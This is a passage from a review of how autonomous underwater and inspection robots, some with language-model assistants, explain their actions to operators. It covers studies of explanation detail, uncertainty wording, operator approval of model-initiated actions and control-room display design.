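An answer can also match the planner's output but address the wrong question. The full GPT-5.4 version called all the expected tools with the expected settings for only 46.8% of questions, although other tools sometimes also led to a correct answer. Suppose an AUV operator asks about adding line 8 to the survey, but the language model sends the planner a request for line 18. The numbers in the answer would all match the planner's output, but the operator would be comparing the wrong plans. The screen should show the request sent to the planner, for example "survey line 18, same recovery point".

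*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models translate the user's question into formal terms, a conventional program works out which goals conflict, and the language models put the answer into words. The translation was correct for 91 of 100 randomly chosen questions. Most errors led to an unnecessary request for clarification or to an answer given without a calculation it needed. The researchers did not measure whether the final wording matched the calculated answer.

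A language model used to check another's answers also needs testing. Ho and colleagues labelled 50 answers by hand and compared their labels with the verdicts of both judge models. Claude Opus 4.8's verdicts matched their labels 87.8% of the time. GPT-5.4's matched 50% of the time, slightly worse than chance after adjusting for how common each label was. The researchers rejected GPT-5.4's verdicts, including its estimate that 65.3% of claims were supported when the full assistant used Claude Opus 4.8 to write the answers. The 90.9% figure relies on Claude Opus 4.8's verdicts, which differed from the researchers' labels on about one answer in eight.

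### Log quotations, fixed messages and control

Quoting a log entry beside each claim in an explanation would let an operator check the claim without searching the whole log. For example, "Surfacing for a satellite fix" might appear with the entry "14:02, position error 31 metres, limit 30". Ordinary software should copy the entry from the log, because a language model could alter a number while repeating it. The quoted entries would expose many invented facts, but the operator would still have to judge whether each entry supports the claimed cause. They also wouldn't reveal a leak alarm that the explanation left out.

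Quotations could make a bad answer more convincing. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people answers from a commercial chatbot with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, and trusted answers less when they checked the citations. The participants were not supervising robots, but an operator watching several vehicles will probably not check every quotation. Quoting a short log entry directly under the claim is likely to work better than linking to a long log.

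Fixed templates seem safer for critical messages, such as warnings of a leak or a failed position sensor. An expert can approve each sentence in advance, and the software can show it immediately, whereas the full GPT-5.4 rover assistant took about 11 seconds per answer. Templates may also be almost as useful. Fouilhé and colleagues had 131 people plan a family's afternoon with either a language-model interface or fixed questions and answers. People using the language model scored an average of 20.8 out of 27, compared with 20.5 for those using the fixed questions and answers. The difference was not statistically significant, although people rated the language-model interface as more helpful. Nobody in the study had to respond to an alarm, so the result supports using templates in emergencies only indirectly.

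Evidence is mixed on whether people prefer explanations from templates or from language models. Unlike the Heriot-Watt participants, the 40 people in the 2023 rescue study preferred a language model's explanations. But experts wrote the Heriot-Watt templates, while those in the rescue study were literal translations of paths through a decision tree, which the researchers included as a low baseline. Which kind people prefer may therefore depend on how well the templates are written.

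*Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) retrieves a prepared explanation from a store of facts and has a language model rewrite it in more natural language. This gives the language model less opportunity to choose the wrong cause, but it could still drop a "not" or turn "possible leak" into "leak", so the operator should also be able to see the original explanation.

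Keeping the language model away from the controls limits the damage when these measures fail. AURA's language models can advise the operator but can't move the vehicle. The later architecture by Ellis and colleagues lets a language model start actions, such as following a path, but the operator can approve or change each one. In the simulated inspection, Qwen2.5 called an average of 7.4 actions, of which 2.4 were wrong, and needed human correction 3.4 times. GPT-OSS made no errors, but it was carrying out a simple plan in perfect conditions. Llama 3 performed so poorly that the researchers left out its results.

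The Qwen2.5 result is good evidence for requiring operator approval, at least with the weaker models. But approval protects the vehicle only if the operator can recognise a wrong action, and they may be relying on the same language model's explanation to do so. Even a model with no access to the controls can affect what the vehicle does by influencing the operator's decisions. A leak alarm should therefore reach the screen directly from the vehicle's data, regardless of the model's explanation.

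## How much an explanation should say

Even when a system has found the right reason, its designers have to decide how much of it to show. An experienced AUV operator may only want "surfacing for a satellite fix", while a beginner may also need some background. If the cause is uncertain, the designers must also choose how many possible reasons to list and how to express the uncertainty.

### Completeness and soundness

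AUV researchers use "completeness" to mean the number of possible reasons an explanation gives, and "soundness" to mean the amount of detail in each one. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues had earlier borrowed both terms from formal logic for a study of music recommendations, *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), but they defined soundness differently. They used completeness to mean how much of the system an explanation describes, and soundness to mean how truthful each part of the explanation is.

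The two meanings of soundness are easy to confuse. An explanation with low soundness in the AUV sense can be perfectly accurate. For example, "Taking a GPS fix" is just as true as a longer sentence about where and why the AUV is taking it. In the music study, the low-soundness explanations were inaccurate because they relied on a very crude surrogate model. The recommender chose songs with 100 decision trees, but the researchers explained its choices with a single test on one feature, such as loudness. A developer who reads that low soundness suits AUV operators should therefore shorten the explanations without making them less faithful.

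Kulesza and colleagues divided 17 people without a computing background into four groups. Each person listened to up to eight recommended songs, read explanations on paper and said why they thought the system had picked each song. The researchers subtracted the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones and scaled the result from 0 to 10. Three of the four highest scores came from the group with the most truthful and most complete explanations, and the two groups with less complete explanations did worst. The three lowest trust scores came from people who had read crude explanations. One of them couldn't understand why the system kept referring to loudness.

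Each group had only four or five members, and the researchers ran no statistical tests. Participants could also spend up to two hours on one playlist, far longer than an operator has when an AUV starts to rise.

### The 2018 study of AUV specialists

In *Explainable Autonomy*, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues tested three styles of explanation on 21 people who worked with AUV software, including operators and engineers. Seven people saw each style. The table paraphrases MIRIAM's answers about an AUV spiralling up.

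| Style | First answer | Answer a little later |
|---|---|---|
| Several brief reasons | Taking a GPS fix, or moving to its safe depth (both medium confidence) | Taking a GPS fix (high confidence) |
| Several detailed reasons | Taking a GPS fix as the survey starts, for better data, or moving to its safe depth of 5 metres (both medium confidence) | Taking a GPS fix as the survey starts, for better data (high confidence) |
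| One detailed reason | Taking a GPS fix as the survey starts, for better data (medium confidence) | The same reason (high confidence) |

The researchers left out the fourth combination, one brief reason, because they thought it would omit too much to be useful.

All participants watched the same three videos in the same order. In one, the first reason became more certain; in another, a different reason became the most likely; and in the third, the operator asked why the vehicle was not going to a target. After each video, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much the explanations had increased their understanding of how AUVs work and what the vehicles were doing.

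| Average rating | Several brief reasons | Several detailed reasons | One detailed reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding how AUVs work | 5.57 | 5.05 | 4.81 |
| Understanding what they were doing | 6.14 | 5.57 | 5.19 |
| Both kinds of understanding | 5.86 | 5.31 | 5.00 |
| Worth reading | 6.24 | 5.76 | 5.62 |
| Trust | 72% | 77% | 68% |

The group given several brief reasons rated its understanding significantly higher than the other two groups did. The groups did not differ statistically significantly in trust or in whether they found the explanations worth reading.

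Chiyah Garcia and colleagues recommend giving several reasons in few words. Their evidence is stronger for the few words than for the several reasons. When two groups differed only in the amount of detail they were given, the group with less detail scored significantly higher. The difference in scores between groups given different numbers of reasons, but otherwise treated the same, fell just short of significance.

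Both findings are weaker than they look. No group watched the videos without explanations, so the study can't show that any style was better than no explanation. It also didn't test what participants understood. They had already rated their knowledge of AUVs at just over 6 out of 7, and may partly have been rating how pleasant the answers were to read.

The statistics raise a further problem. The researchers used a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the scores and measures how far apart the groups' average ranks are. Without tied scores, the formula is

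$$H = \frac{12}{N(N+1)}\sum_{j} n_j\left(\bar{R}_j - \frac{N+1}{2}\right)^2$$

where $N$ is the total number of scores, $n_j$ is the number in group $j$, and $\bar{R}_j$ is that group's average rank. The reported value for the combined understanding rating is 17.8. With one score per person, three groups of seven would produce that value if they didn't overlap at all. Their average ranks would then be 4, 11 and 18, so

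$$H = \frac{12}{21 \times 22} \times 7 \times (49 + 0 + 49) \approx 17.8$$

The scores of the top, middle and bottom groups would have had to not overlap at all. That is implausible because the reported averages are too close together and the scores too spread out. The researchers therefore probably counted each person's three videos as separate observations, which would give 63 scores instead of 21. Even then, 17.8 looks high for averages this close.

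Counting the videos separately makes the result look firmer than it is, because someone who rates one video generously will probably rate the other two generously as well. If the correlation between one person's ratings were 0.7, the 63 scores would carry about as much information as

$$\frac{63}{1 + (3-1)\times 0.7} \approx 26$$

independent ones. The test would treat them as 63 separate opinions and so underestimate how easily chance could produce the difference. In groups of seven, four people who each rated their understanding one point higher would account for the whole gap between 5.31 and 5.86.

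The ratings also changed over the session. The group that saw one detailed reason became steadier in its view that it was learning how AUVs work, and by the third video it gave the highest rating of the three groups. Its members may have needed time to get used to the style, or the style may have suited the third question, but it is impossible to tell which because the order of the videos was fixed. The study supports trying brief explanations first, but a company should still test them on its own operators.

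### What lay readers need

People who don't know the robot have different needs. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, studied a simulated robot that was supposed to carry objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter. Each failure had one of six causes, such as the object being hidden from view. Seventy non-experts were first asked to identify the cause of six failures and a solution for each, without any explanation. They then did the same for twelve more failures, either with one of four kinds of explanation or still without one.

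Messages that gave the circumstances of a failure, such as the object being hidden, helped people identify the cause more than messages that only named the failed action. They also helped people choose a solution, compared with no message. Das and colleagues also recommend including the robot's last successful action, but their evidence for this is weaker. They found that messages with this history were better than no message, but this doesn't show that history improves a message that already gives the circumstances.

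Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023), in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, adapted these messages for a remote inspection robot. Their 238 lay participants watched videos of a simulated robot failing in five ways and identified the fault before and after reading the robot's message. Each person saw one of five wordings. The table paraphrases the wordings for a robot with a low battery and compares their effects with those of the control message.

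| Wording | Message | Accuracy | Confidence | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | My goal was to get from A to B | – | – | – |
| Action | I could not follow my path | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
| Action and circumstances | I could not follow my path because hard work had left me low on power | Higher | Higher | No significant change |
| Action and history | I set off, slowed down, stopped and could not go on | No significant change | Higher | No significant change |
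| All three | I set off, then stopped because hard work had left me low on power, and could not go on | Higher | Higher | Higher |

The gain in accuracy is real but unsurprising, because the messages practically contained the answer. Someone who has just read "low on power" is unlikely to blame an obstacle. The study therefore shows that lay readers use a stated cause, but not that they understand the robot well enough to diagnose its next fault. It also can't show whether people would notice a false message, because all the messages were true.

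The history-only message is more worrying because people became more confident in their diagnosis without becoming more accurate, even though the message mostly retold the video and didn't give a cause. Robb and colleagues warn that such misplaced confidence could have serious consequences. It would be especially bad in beginners, since the novices in Jiang and colleagues' tunnel study were already as confident as the experts but placed worse waypoints.

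Length alone can have a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people answers from language models that are now old. Each answer came with a long explanation, a short one, or only a statement of how sure the model was. People were most confident in the answers with long explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement. An operator may likewise find a paragraph about an ascent more convincing than a single line, even if the paragraph contains no better evidence.

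More detail can also fail to help people act. *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 55 people who had never worked physically with robots helped a real one put objects on a shelf. The robot failed in three main ways, and explained each failure briefly, with a cause, or with a cause and its last successful step.

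Everyone could help when the robot failed to pick up an object, whichever explanation they heard, because the problem was obvious. When the robot couldn't carry an object, 9 of 11 people succeeded with the brief explanation, 6 of 11 when it also gave the cause, and 32 of 33 with the fullest explanation. When it couldn't reach the right place on the shelf, 2 of 11 succeeded with the brief explanation and 20 of 33 with the fullest. Many of those who failed apparently put the object on the wrong shelf.

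Part of that last gain probably came from a more specific request. The brief version asked the person to place the object, while the fullest one asked them to place it in the spot the robot couldn't reach. A robot that needs help should therefore explain both what went wrong and what the person needs to do.

### Reconciling experts and beginners

The specialists in the 2018 study liked brief reasons, while the lay readers in the 2023 study did better with more context. These results conflict less than they seem to. The first study measured how well people felt they understood, and the second measured whether they could name the fault. The brief explanations also differed in content, since "Taking a GPS fix" gives the purpose of the ascent but "I could not follow my path" does not state the cause.

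Specialists seemed happy to lose background detail, such as the fact that a GPS fix improves the survey data, which they probably already knew. The lay readers lacked the one fact that distinguished a low battery from the other possible faults. A specialist watching from shore would need that fact too, because a robot's battery level isn't visible on video.

A message for experts or beginners should therefore include the fact that distinguishes between the likely causes, and leave out events the operator has just watched. For the rising AUV, an expert might see "satellite fix: position error 31 metres, limit 30". A beginner's message might add that the error grows under water and that the vehicle surfaces now and then to correct it. This recommendation is a reasonable inference from two different experiments, not a finding of either. No published study has yet given both groups the same wordings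 and tested what they understood.

*Improving robot understanding using conversational AI* (2025) treats how precise a message is and whether it includes a reason as independent settings, so a designer can shorten a message without removing the reason. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) defined experts and novices by the visual information they were given, and found a gap in how well the two groups could act on a robot's requests for help. It suggests that describing an object's appearance and location might narrow the gap. An experienced operator with a poor camera view may therefore need the same extra description as a beginner.

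Explanations can also include less background as people learn. In Khanna and colleagues' study, some participants heard full explanations in the first round and shorter ones later. In the later rounds, they did not perform significantly differently from participants who still heard full explanations. With 11 people in each group, though, the study could easily have missed a real difference. One group's performance fell when it received no spoken explanation in the fourth round.

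Offshore, it would be safer to decide how much to shorten explanations separately for each kind of event, because an operator who has seen 50 satellite fixes may never have seen a leak. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes software that looks up what a user already knows before deciding how much detail to include. Repeating something familiar wastes a few seconds, but if the software wrongly treats something as known, it could leave out the fact that the operator needs.

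### Wording uncertainty

MIRIAM could use phrases such as "probably" or "it is likely that" instead of confidence labels. In *Explain Yourself*, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues mention informal feedback that such wording may reduce users' confidence in the system and may be unsuitable for high-risk work. They don't say how many users gave this feedback, and they left the question to later research.

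People sometimes like a machine to show its uncertainty. Most participants in *Uncertainty on Display* (2025), a study of pedestrians and automated vehicles, preferred vehicles that showed their confidence explicitly, although one only wanted to know whether they could cross. People should also have some doubt about a robot's reason when it may well be wrong, but wording that expresses uncertainty fails if it makes them doubt good reasons as much as bad ones.

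Expressing uncertainty in vague words seems to reduce trust more than giving a numerical range. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) gave 1,122 people a short text containing an estimate, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Average trust in the number was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with a range (not a significant drop), and 3.51 with a statement that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* found the same pattern in a later study in several countries, although there the range also slightly reduced trust in the number.

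That suggests writing "position error 27 to 35 metres" instead of "position error is uncertain". The result applies less clearly to causes. A range describes one quantity, but an operator facing a possible leak has to choose between different explanations. The participants in these studies also had no decisions to make.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested confidence labels in a task closer to an operator's. They had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles for a series of missions, with advice from a program that was right 75% of the time. For about half the students, the program also labelled its advice "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The students knew these labels meant the advice was right 90% and 60% of the time, respectively, and the labels were accurate.

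| | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Students without labels | 88% | 73% |
| Students with labels | 89% | 72% |
| "Highly confident" advice | 91% | 64% |
| "Somewhat confident" advice | 87% | 74% |

The labels changed what students did without making them more accurate overall. "Highly confident" made them more willing to accept advice, whether correct or wrong, and "somewhat confident" made them more willing to reject it. Displaying the program's calculations helped more. Among students without labels, it raised the acceptance of correct advice from 85% to 91% but barely changed the rejection of wrong advice.

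Other studies have found similar blanket reactions. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment in which pilots received advice about ice on their aircraft, along with the system's current confidence. The pilots relied on the system less blindly, but many rejected all low-confidence advice, even though some of it was right. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which hedges such as "I'm not sure" made people less confident and less willing to accept answers, but no more accurate. Marking uncertainty more finely may not solve this. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of marking uncertainty in different parts of a language model's answer and found no significant difference in people's confidence in the answer.

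Some evidence favours hedging, provided the words match the real chance of being right. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which a language model's wording matched its internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They still didn't answer more questions correctly, probably because they didn't know enough to find a better answer. An AUV operator who doubts a reason has more options, such as checking a second sensor or asking the vehicle for another reading.

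It is important to check how reliable a confidence label is. MIRIAM's "high confidence" is not a measured success rate, but engineers could calculate one by comparing the reasons it gave in the past with the full logs of recovered vehicles. If 83 of 100 "high confidence" reasons were right, the display could show that figure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes testing whether reliability figures based on a system's actual behaviour guide users better than the system's own statements of confidence. It leaves open whether to use percentages, labels or other signals.

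For now, the most sensible wording for an AUV probably combines a plain label, the evidence behind it and a way to settle the doubt. For example, "Satellite fix or leak, cannot tell yet: position error over limit, hull humidity rising, next leak reading at 14:07" makes the uncertainty clear without the word "probably" and gives the operator a time to check again.

### Reasons that change

The reason changed in the second video of the 2018 study. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues say this affected the one-reason group most, and suggest that it may help to explain that group's lower trust. The other two groups had already seen the eventual reason on the list.

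A list of reasons is also safer when the less likely cause is the dangerous one. Suppose there is an 85% chance, based on the data, that the AUV is surfacing for a satellite fix and a 15% chance that it has a leak. Under MIRIAM's rules, a one-reason display would show the satellite fix with high confidence, but an operator who knew about the 15% might well call a recovery crew. Which reasons to show should therefore depend on how serious they are as well as how likely. The 2018 videos did not include a case like this.

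When the reason given for an action changes, the operator needs to know whether the vehicle's situation changed or the system corrected its explanation based on new information. "14:05: leak detected after the AUV began surfacing for a satellite fix" means the first reason was correct and a new problem has appeared. "14:05: leak caused the ascent, earlier reason was wrong" means the operator spent three minutes acting on a mistake and may need to reconsider any decisions made in that time.

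## Where and when explanations are shown

A corrected explanation helps only if the operator notices it. An operator watching the map may miss a new line in a chat window, and one on the phone to a supply ship may miss a spoken warning. Designers therefore have to decide where and when to present each explanation, as well as how to word it.

### Maps, panels, alerts, chat and sound

The table is a rough guide to what each kind of display does well and how much attention it takes.

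| Display | Conveys well | Conveys badly | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map with predicted path | Where the robot is and where it is going | Why it chose that path | A glance, if the operator is looking |
| Status panel | Behaviour, battery, state of the link | Which reading caused a decision | A glance per robot, but small changes are easy to miss |
| Alert | That someone needs to act now | Background and alternatives | Interrupts other work |
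| Chat | Reasons, and answers to "why not?" | Positions and shapes | Reading, plus typing to ask |
| Speech | A short message when eyes and hands are busy | Lists and numbers | Listening until it ends, with nothing left to reread |
| Sound without words | That something has changed | What has changed | Little, unless there are many sounds |

A predicted path lets the operator compare what the robot does with what it planned to do, but the path is provisional if the robot can change its plan. *Keep Me in the Loop* (Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2018) describes how SeeByte's SeeTrack display draws a "rehearsal track" before launch to show how the software predicts the vehicles will complete the mission. Each vehicle may later depart from this track. If an AUV drops two survey lines and the old track stays on the map, the vehicle will look lost when it is following a new plan. The display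 should redraw the track or mark it as out of date.

A map can also help people notice hazards that are missing from the software. At Equinor's Northern Lights site, an ANYmal robot called Roberta tripped and fell into a ditch, according to Offshore Technology. Staff had cordoned off the ditch but had not yet entered it in the robot's mission. A map showing the route and the mission's forbidden areas might have allowed someone who knew the site to notice that the ditch was missing. An explanation of the route wouldn't have helped, because the software had no information about the ditch.

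Robots' own maps are often hard for people to read. One supplier interviewed by Offshore Engineer (2025) turns laser scans into a 3D model of the plant that looks like a computer game. The model is easier to follow, but its realism could mislead an operator if it still shows a clear walkway where someone left a hose that morning.

Status panels often use colour. Emesent's *Mission Status Indicator* lists the colours on the panel for the company's mapping unit, which is used on drones and ground robots. Blue covers states such as idle and starting, yellow means the unit is running its checks, red means at least one check has failed, and green means the unit is running. When the panel is red, the operator can see at a glance that there is a problem, but has to find out which check or checks failed.

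Emesent's alerts are more informative. For a loss of navigation, the company's *Notification during mission* gives the fault (no usable position estimate), what the robot will do (return home) and what the operator should do (take control and bring it back manually). An AUV could use the same pattern: "Leak detected, surfacing now, send the recovery boat."

### A map with a chat window

*Keep Me in the Loop* is the main study of adding chat to an AUV operator's map. The researchers put a chat window for MIRIAM beside SeeTrack's map and status table. Every participant had both the map and the chat, so the study did not compare this setup with graphics alone. The paper still presents its results as evidence that chat can improve situation awareness over graphics alone.

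The 16 participants all worked on developing SeeTrack. They watched a recording of a simulated AUV mission at eight times normal speed and could type questions to MIRIAM. The experimenter paused the mission at set points to ask a total of eight questions, which tested perception (e.g. where the vehicle was), comprehension (e.g. how the mission was going) and projection (e.g. whether the battery would last to the recovery point). After each answer, participants said whether it had come from the chat, from SeeTrack or from both.

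Participants answered 85.2% of the questions correctly on average, with individual scores from 62.5% to 100%. They used the chat for an average of 6.3 of the eight answers and SeeTrack for 3.9. People who relied more on the chat tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.72), and people who relied more on SeeTrack tended to score lower (−0.58). Both correlations control for how much each person prefers to think in diagrams.

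The correlations don't show that chat caused the better scores. The questions may have suited the chat, since MIRIAM could answer a question about progress with an exact figure, such as "20% of Survey0", while someone reading the map might have had to estimate. Participants also seem to have been able to look up answers during the pauses, in which case the scores partly measured how well they could find information. An operator who can find the battery level when asked may not have known that it was falling. A better experiment would randomly assign people to a map with or without chat and blank the screens before each question.

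The participants' comments are more useful for design. One thought operators would use the chat to confirm what they saw on the map and so feel more comfortable making decisions. Another wanted positions mentioned in the chat to appear on the map. A third asked what a "general electric fault" was, and MIRIAM could not explain it.

MIRIAM answered 86.4% of questions appropriately, but only 78.8% when misspelled questions and those outside its subject were included. An operator would therefore have to rephrase or give up on about one question in five. During an alarm, buttons for the most common questions would probably be safer than a text box.

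### Talking assistants

*Exploring Interaction with Remote Autonomous Systems* (2019) had twelve marine scientists and engineers use a prototype conversational agent, and drew nine design recommendations from the findings about its content and style. A study like this can improve a conversational agent, but it can't show whether operators would do better with one than with an ordinary screen.

The Heriot-Watt group also tried giving the assistant a face, using a Furhat, a robot head with a projected face that can turn, change expression and look at people. *Challenges in Collaborative HRI for Remote Robot Teams* (Hastie, Robb and colleagues, 2019) describes the first trial, in which 25 people on the group's campus had three minutes to deal with a simulated oil-rig emergency. Each person did this once by choosing the robots and their destinations, and once by approving the assistant's proposals.

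Overall, trust did not differ significantly between the two arrangements. People who began by approving proposals expected the assistant to make errors 10% of the time, compared with 20% for those who began by choosing. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one item on a 14-item questionnaire and the researchers apparently added the comparison after finding no overall difference. The trial did not test whether having a face matters, because everyone dealt with the same robot head.

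*Seeing eye to eye* (Robb, Lopes and colleagues, 2023) did compare the head with an ordinary smart speaker. The 31 participants, all but one of them students, managed two drones and two wheeled robots during a simulated fire on an offshore platform. Each person used both the head and the speaker, which had the same voice. A hidden experimenter chose what the assistants said from prepared lines.

| Measure | Robot head | Smart speaker |
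|---|---|---|
| Average trust score out of 100 | 83.6 | 83.0 |
| Would trust it more in an emergency | 54% | 23% |
| Median time to choose a robot when asked | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Median share of time spent looking at it | 5% to 8%, depending on the stage | Under 1% |

The difference in trust scores was not statistically significant, but the other three differences were. Robb and colleagues interpret the extra looking at the face as engagement. It could also be a drawback, since participants looking at the face were not looking at the robots on the screen, and four found the face distracting. The study measured how quickly people chose a robot, but not whether they chose well. Saving about half a second on a decision also matters little when the emergency takes four minutes to resolve.

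Hastie and colleagues suggest that a face could express uncertainty about what an underwater robot is doing. But a list of possible causes would be more precise than a doubtful expression for an operator deciding whether to call a recovery crew. Neither trial tested explanations of the robots' decisions, so there is little reason yet to put a talking head in a control room.

### A layered display

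A layered display shows what the system detects, then how it judges the situation, then what it plans. The idea comes from the three levels of situation awareness, which are perception, comprehension and projection. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) cites the Situation Awareness-based Transparency framework, which organises information under these levels.

The table sketches such a display for two robots that have just done something unexpected.

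| Layer | AUV rising during a pipeline survey | Legged robot turning back at a stairway |
|---|---|---|
| Detects | Position error 31 metres, hull dry, battery 62%, all read at 14:02 | Object on the third step, with a camera picture |
| Judges | Position error is over the 30-metre limit | The stairway is blocked and the east stairs are clear |
| Plans | Surface at the marked point in four minutes, take a satellite fix, resume line 4 | Take the east stairs and reach the pump eight minutes late |

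On the screen, the plan could appear as a line on the map with one sentence above it. The judgement would go below that sentence, and the operator could click to open the readings. This puts the plan first, as van de Merwe and colleagues did for ships. A few readings, including the leak sensor's, should always be visible, because an operator who believes the ascent is routine has no reason to click to see them.

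The screen should highlight the position error and its limit, so that the operator doesn't have to guess which reading caused the ascent. The layers can also help the operator spot a mistake, for example if the screen shows rising hull humidity beneath a judgement that mentions only the position error.

These benefits are plausible. Researchers have tested layered displays with ship navigators and other users, but the results may not carry over to people who supervise inspection robots.

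### Pictures and sound in a robot-arm study

A June 2026 study by Belsare and colleagues directly compared visual and spoken feedback. It took place on a university campus in Utah, not offshore, with 25 participants from the campus. They used a game controller to steer a robot arm that also acted to assist them.

The software guessed which object a person wanted and blended its own command with theirs:

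$$u = (1-\alpha)\,u_h + \alpha\,u_r$$

Here $u_h$ is the person's command, $u_r$ is the software's command, and $u$ is the movement the arm makes. The value of $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the software's confidence in its guess. If the software assigns high confidence to the wrong object, the arm pulls away from where the person is steering, and the person may not know why.

In the first task, participants put bottles and condiments on a two-level shelf. In the second, they picked three items out of a cluttered group of six and put them in the right recycling bins. They did each task under six conditions, in random order, and afterwards chose the condition they preferred.

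| Condition | Preferred for shelving | Preferred for sorting |
|---|---|---|
| No help from the software | 4% | 8% |
| Help without feedback | 8% | 4% |
| Best guess shown on a screen | 24% | 48% |
| All guesses shown with confidence scores | 52% | 16% |
| Best guess spoken | 12% | 16% |
| Likely guesses spoken with confidence scores | 0% | 8% |

The study measured how much of the time the software's guess matched the person's real goal, and how often the guess changed. All four kinds of feedback significantly improved both measures compared with help alone, and none was significantly better than the others. People apparently steered more clearly once they knew what the software had guessed.

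Showing the best guess on a screen raised trust in the sorting task from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale. No other kind of feedback significantly increased trust in either task. When participants compared pictures and speech directly, they said pictures helped them understand the robot's plan better and trust it more. One said they could not concentrate because the longer spoken messages were so distracting.

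The participants in Utah steered continuously with the arm in front of them, so speech competed with a task that already needed their full attention. By contrast, an AUV operator watching several vehicles through a long shift may be looking at the wrong screen when something happens, and a sound could direct them to the right one. The Utah study also tested transparency rather than explanation, since the feedback showed what the software had guessed but not why.

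The study's most useful result for control rooms is probably that more than half the participants wanted every guess and score in the simple task, but only 16% did in the cluttered one. An operator may likewise want less detail about each robot when more is going on.

### Sending a reason or waiting for a question

Messages sent without a request reach operators who don't know they should ask, like most participants in the CSIRO tunnel study when the robot took a poor route. Answers on request, however, don't interrupt anyone and let the operator choose how much detail to get.

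MIRIAM both reports events and faults without prompting and answers questions. It also pins critical alerts so that later messages don't push them out of sight. Five of the 16 participants in the 2018 study made positive comments about its notifications, while two thought there was sometimes too much information. That may be partly because the recording ran at eight times normal speed. In the paper's sample conversation, two routine updates come about five minutes apart, which would be 38 seconds at that speed.

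A sensible rule would be for the robot to give a reason unprompted when it departs from the plan the operator last saw, or when the operator has to decide something. It can explain routine actions only when asked. The operator could then take silence to mean that the robot was following its plan, as long as the screen also showed that the link was working.

The explanation should come before the action if possible, because an operator who learns the reason for a turn after the vessel has turned can only try to reverse it. Hastie and colleagues planned a display that would show the supervisor each new plan, along with possible conflicts between robots and people and each robot's expected battery state. The supervisor could then choose among alternative plans, change one or approve only part of it. *Supporting Explainable Planning and Human-Aware Mission Specification* (Craenen, Munafò and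 colleagues, 2025) describes continuing work on a tool that would support AUV operators from planning through to the mission itself.

Advance approval suits a platform robot with a good radio link. An AUV with a leak should surface first and explain on the way up, because it could be lost while waiting for an answer over a slow acoustic link.

### One robot or a fleet

A display for one robot has room for all three layers. A display for six robots would have 18, most of which the operator wouldn't need. A fleet display should give each robot one line showing its current behaviour and any decision it needs from the operator, and open the full layers only for the robot the operator selects. It should also keep the most serious problem at the top, so that a newer message about a routine satellite position fix doesn't push a leak down the list.

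The display in the 2023 platform-fire experiment had a plan of the installation in the centre and, in each corner, a camera view from one of the four robots. It showed where the robots were and what they could see, but not why they acted as they did. The layout could hardly fit 20 robots.

Hastie and colleagues describe two chat arrangements. In one, operators and robots share a group chat, where an operator can ask a particular drone for its status or send it to inspect a tower. In the other, a single assistant such as MIRIAM reports on all the vehicles. A group chat makes it clear which robot each message is about, but routine updates from six vehicles would quickly fill it. A single assistant could combine updates, for example by reporting that three AUVs are surfacing because of the same strong current. But if it left out a fourth AUV with a leak, the operator might not notice. The researchers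 did not compare the two arrangements.

### Screens in use at energy companies

Public descriptions of the software that energy companies use mention a robot's status far more than the reasons for its actions. Oil & Gas Journal's *Ground robots head offshore* describes a program for planning missions, a dashboard for robot health and failures, and another for reviewing sensor data and machine-learning results. According to JPT's *TotalEnergies Most Complex Robot Pilot Underway Offshore Angola*, TotalEnergies uses a supervision system, based on video-game technology, to plan the trial's inspection missions and send data to the control room.

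Equinor publishes the code of its tools, so outsiders can examine them more closely. Its operators mainly use *Flotilla* to work with multiple robots at multiple facilities. One of those robots is Roberta, at Northern Lights, a carbon dioxide terminal on the Norwegian coast. Bailey reports in *Robotics in Practice*, an article based on material from ANYbotics, that Roberta completes about 180 inspections a day and sends data on its health and anomalies to Flotilla. Operators can watch and control the robot from mobile devices.

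A second Equinor program, *ISAR*, passes missions to the robot and follows their progress. According to its documentation, it has states such as "idle", "monitor" and "paused", and can publish parts of its internal state whenever they change. These are status messages, and neither program's documentation mentions a function that gives the operator a reason for a robot's choice. The documentation also describes little of what appears on the screen, so Flotilla may show more, such as the cause of a failed task.

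Even the status can be wrong. A July 2024 entry in Equinor's public list of software faults described robots that sometimes got stuck as "offline" in ISAR while Flotilla still listed them as available. An operator who saw only Flotilla might send a mission to such a robot and not know why nothing happened.

The lack of reasons matters less for Equinor's present inspection rounds than it would for a robot that plans its own. By default, ISAR carries out tasks in the order the mission lists them, so an operator can check the mission to see why the robot is going to a particular gauge next. The robot's own software still makes some choices, such as how to get around an obstacle, and an operator might well ask about those.

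Developers can also replace ISAR's fixed task order with a program that selects the next task, perhaps based on the battery level or a gas reading. The documented function returns only the task, so developers would also have to add a way to send the reason for each choice to the operator's screen.

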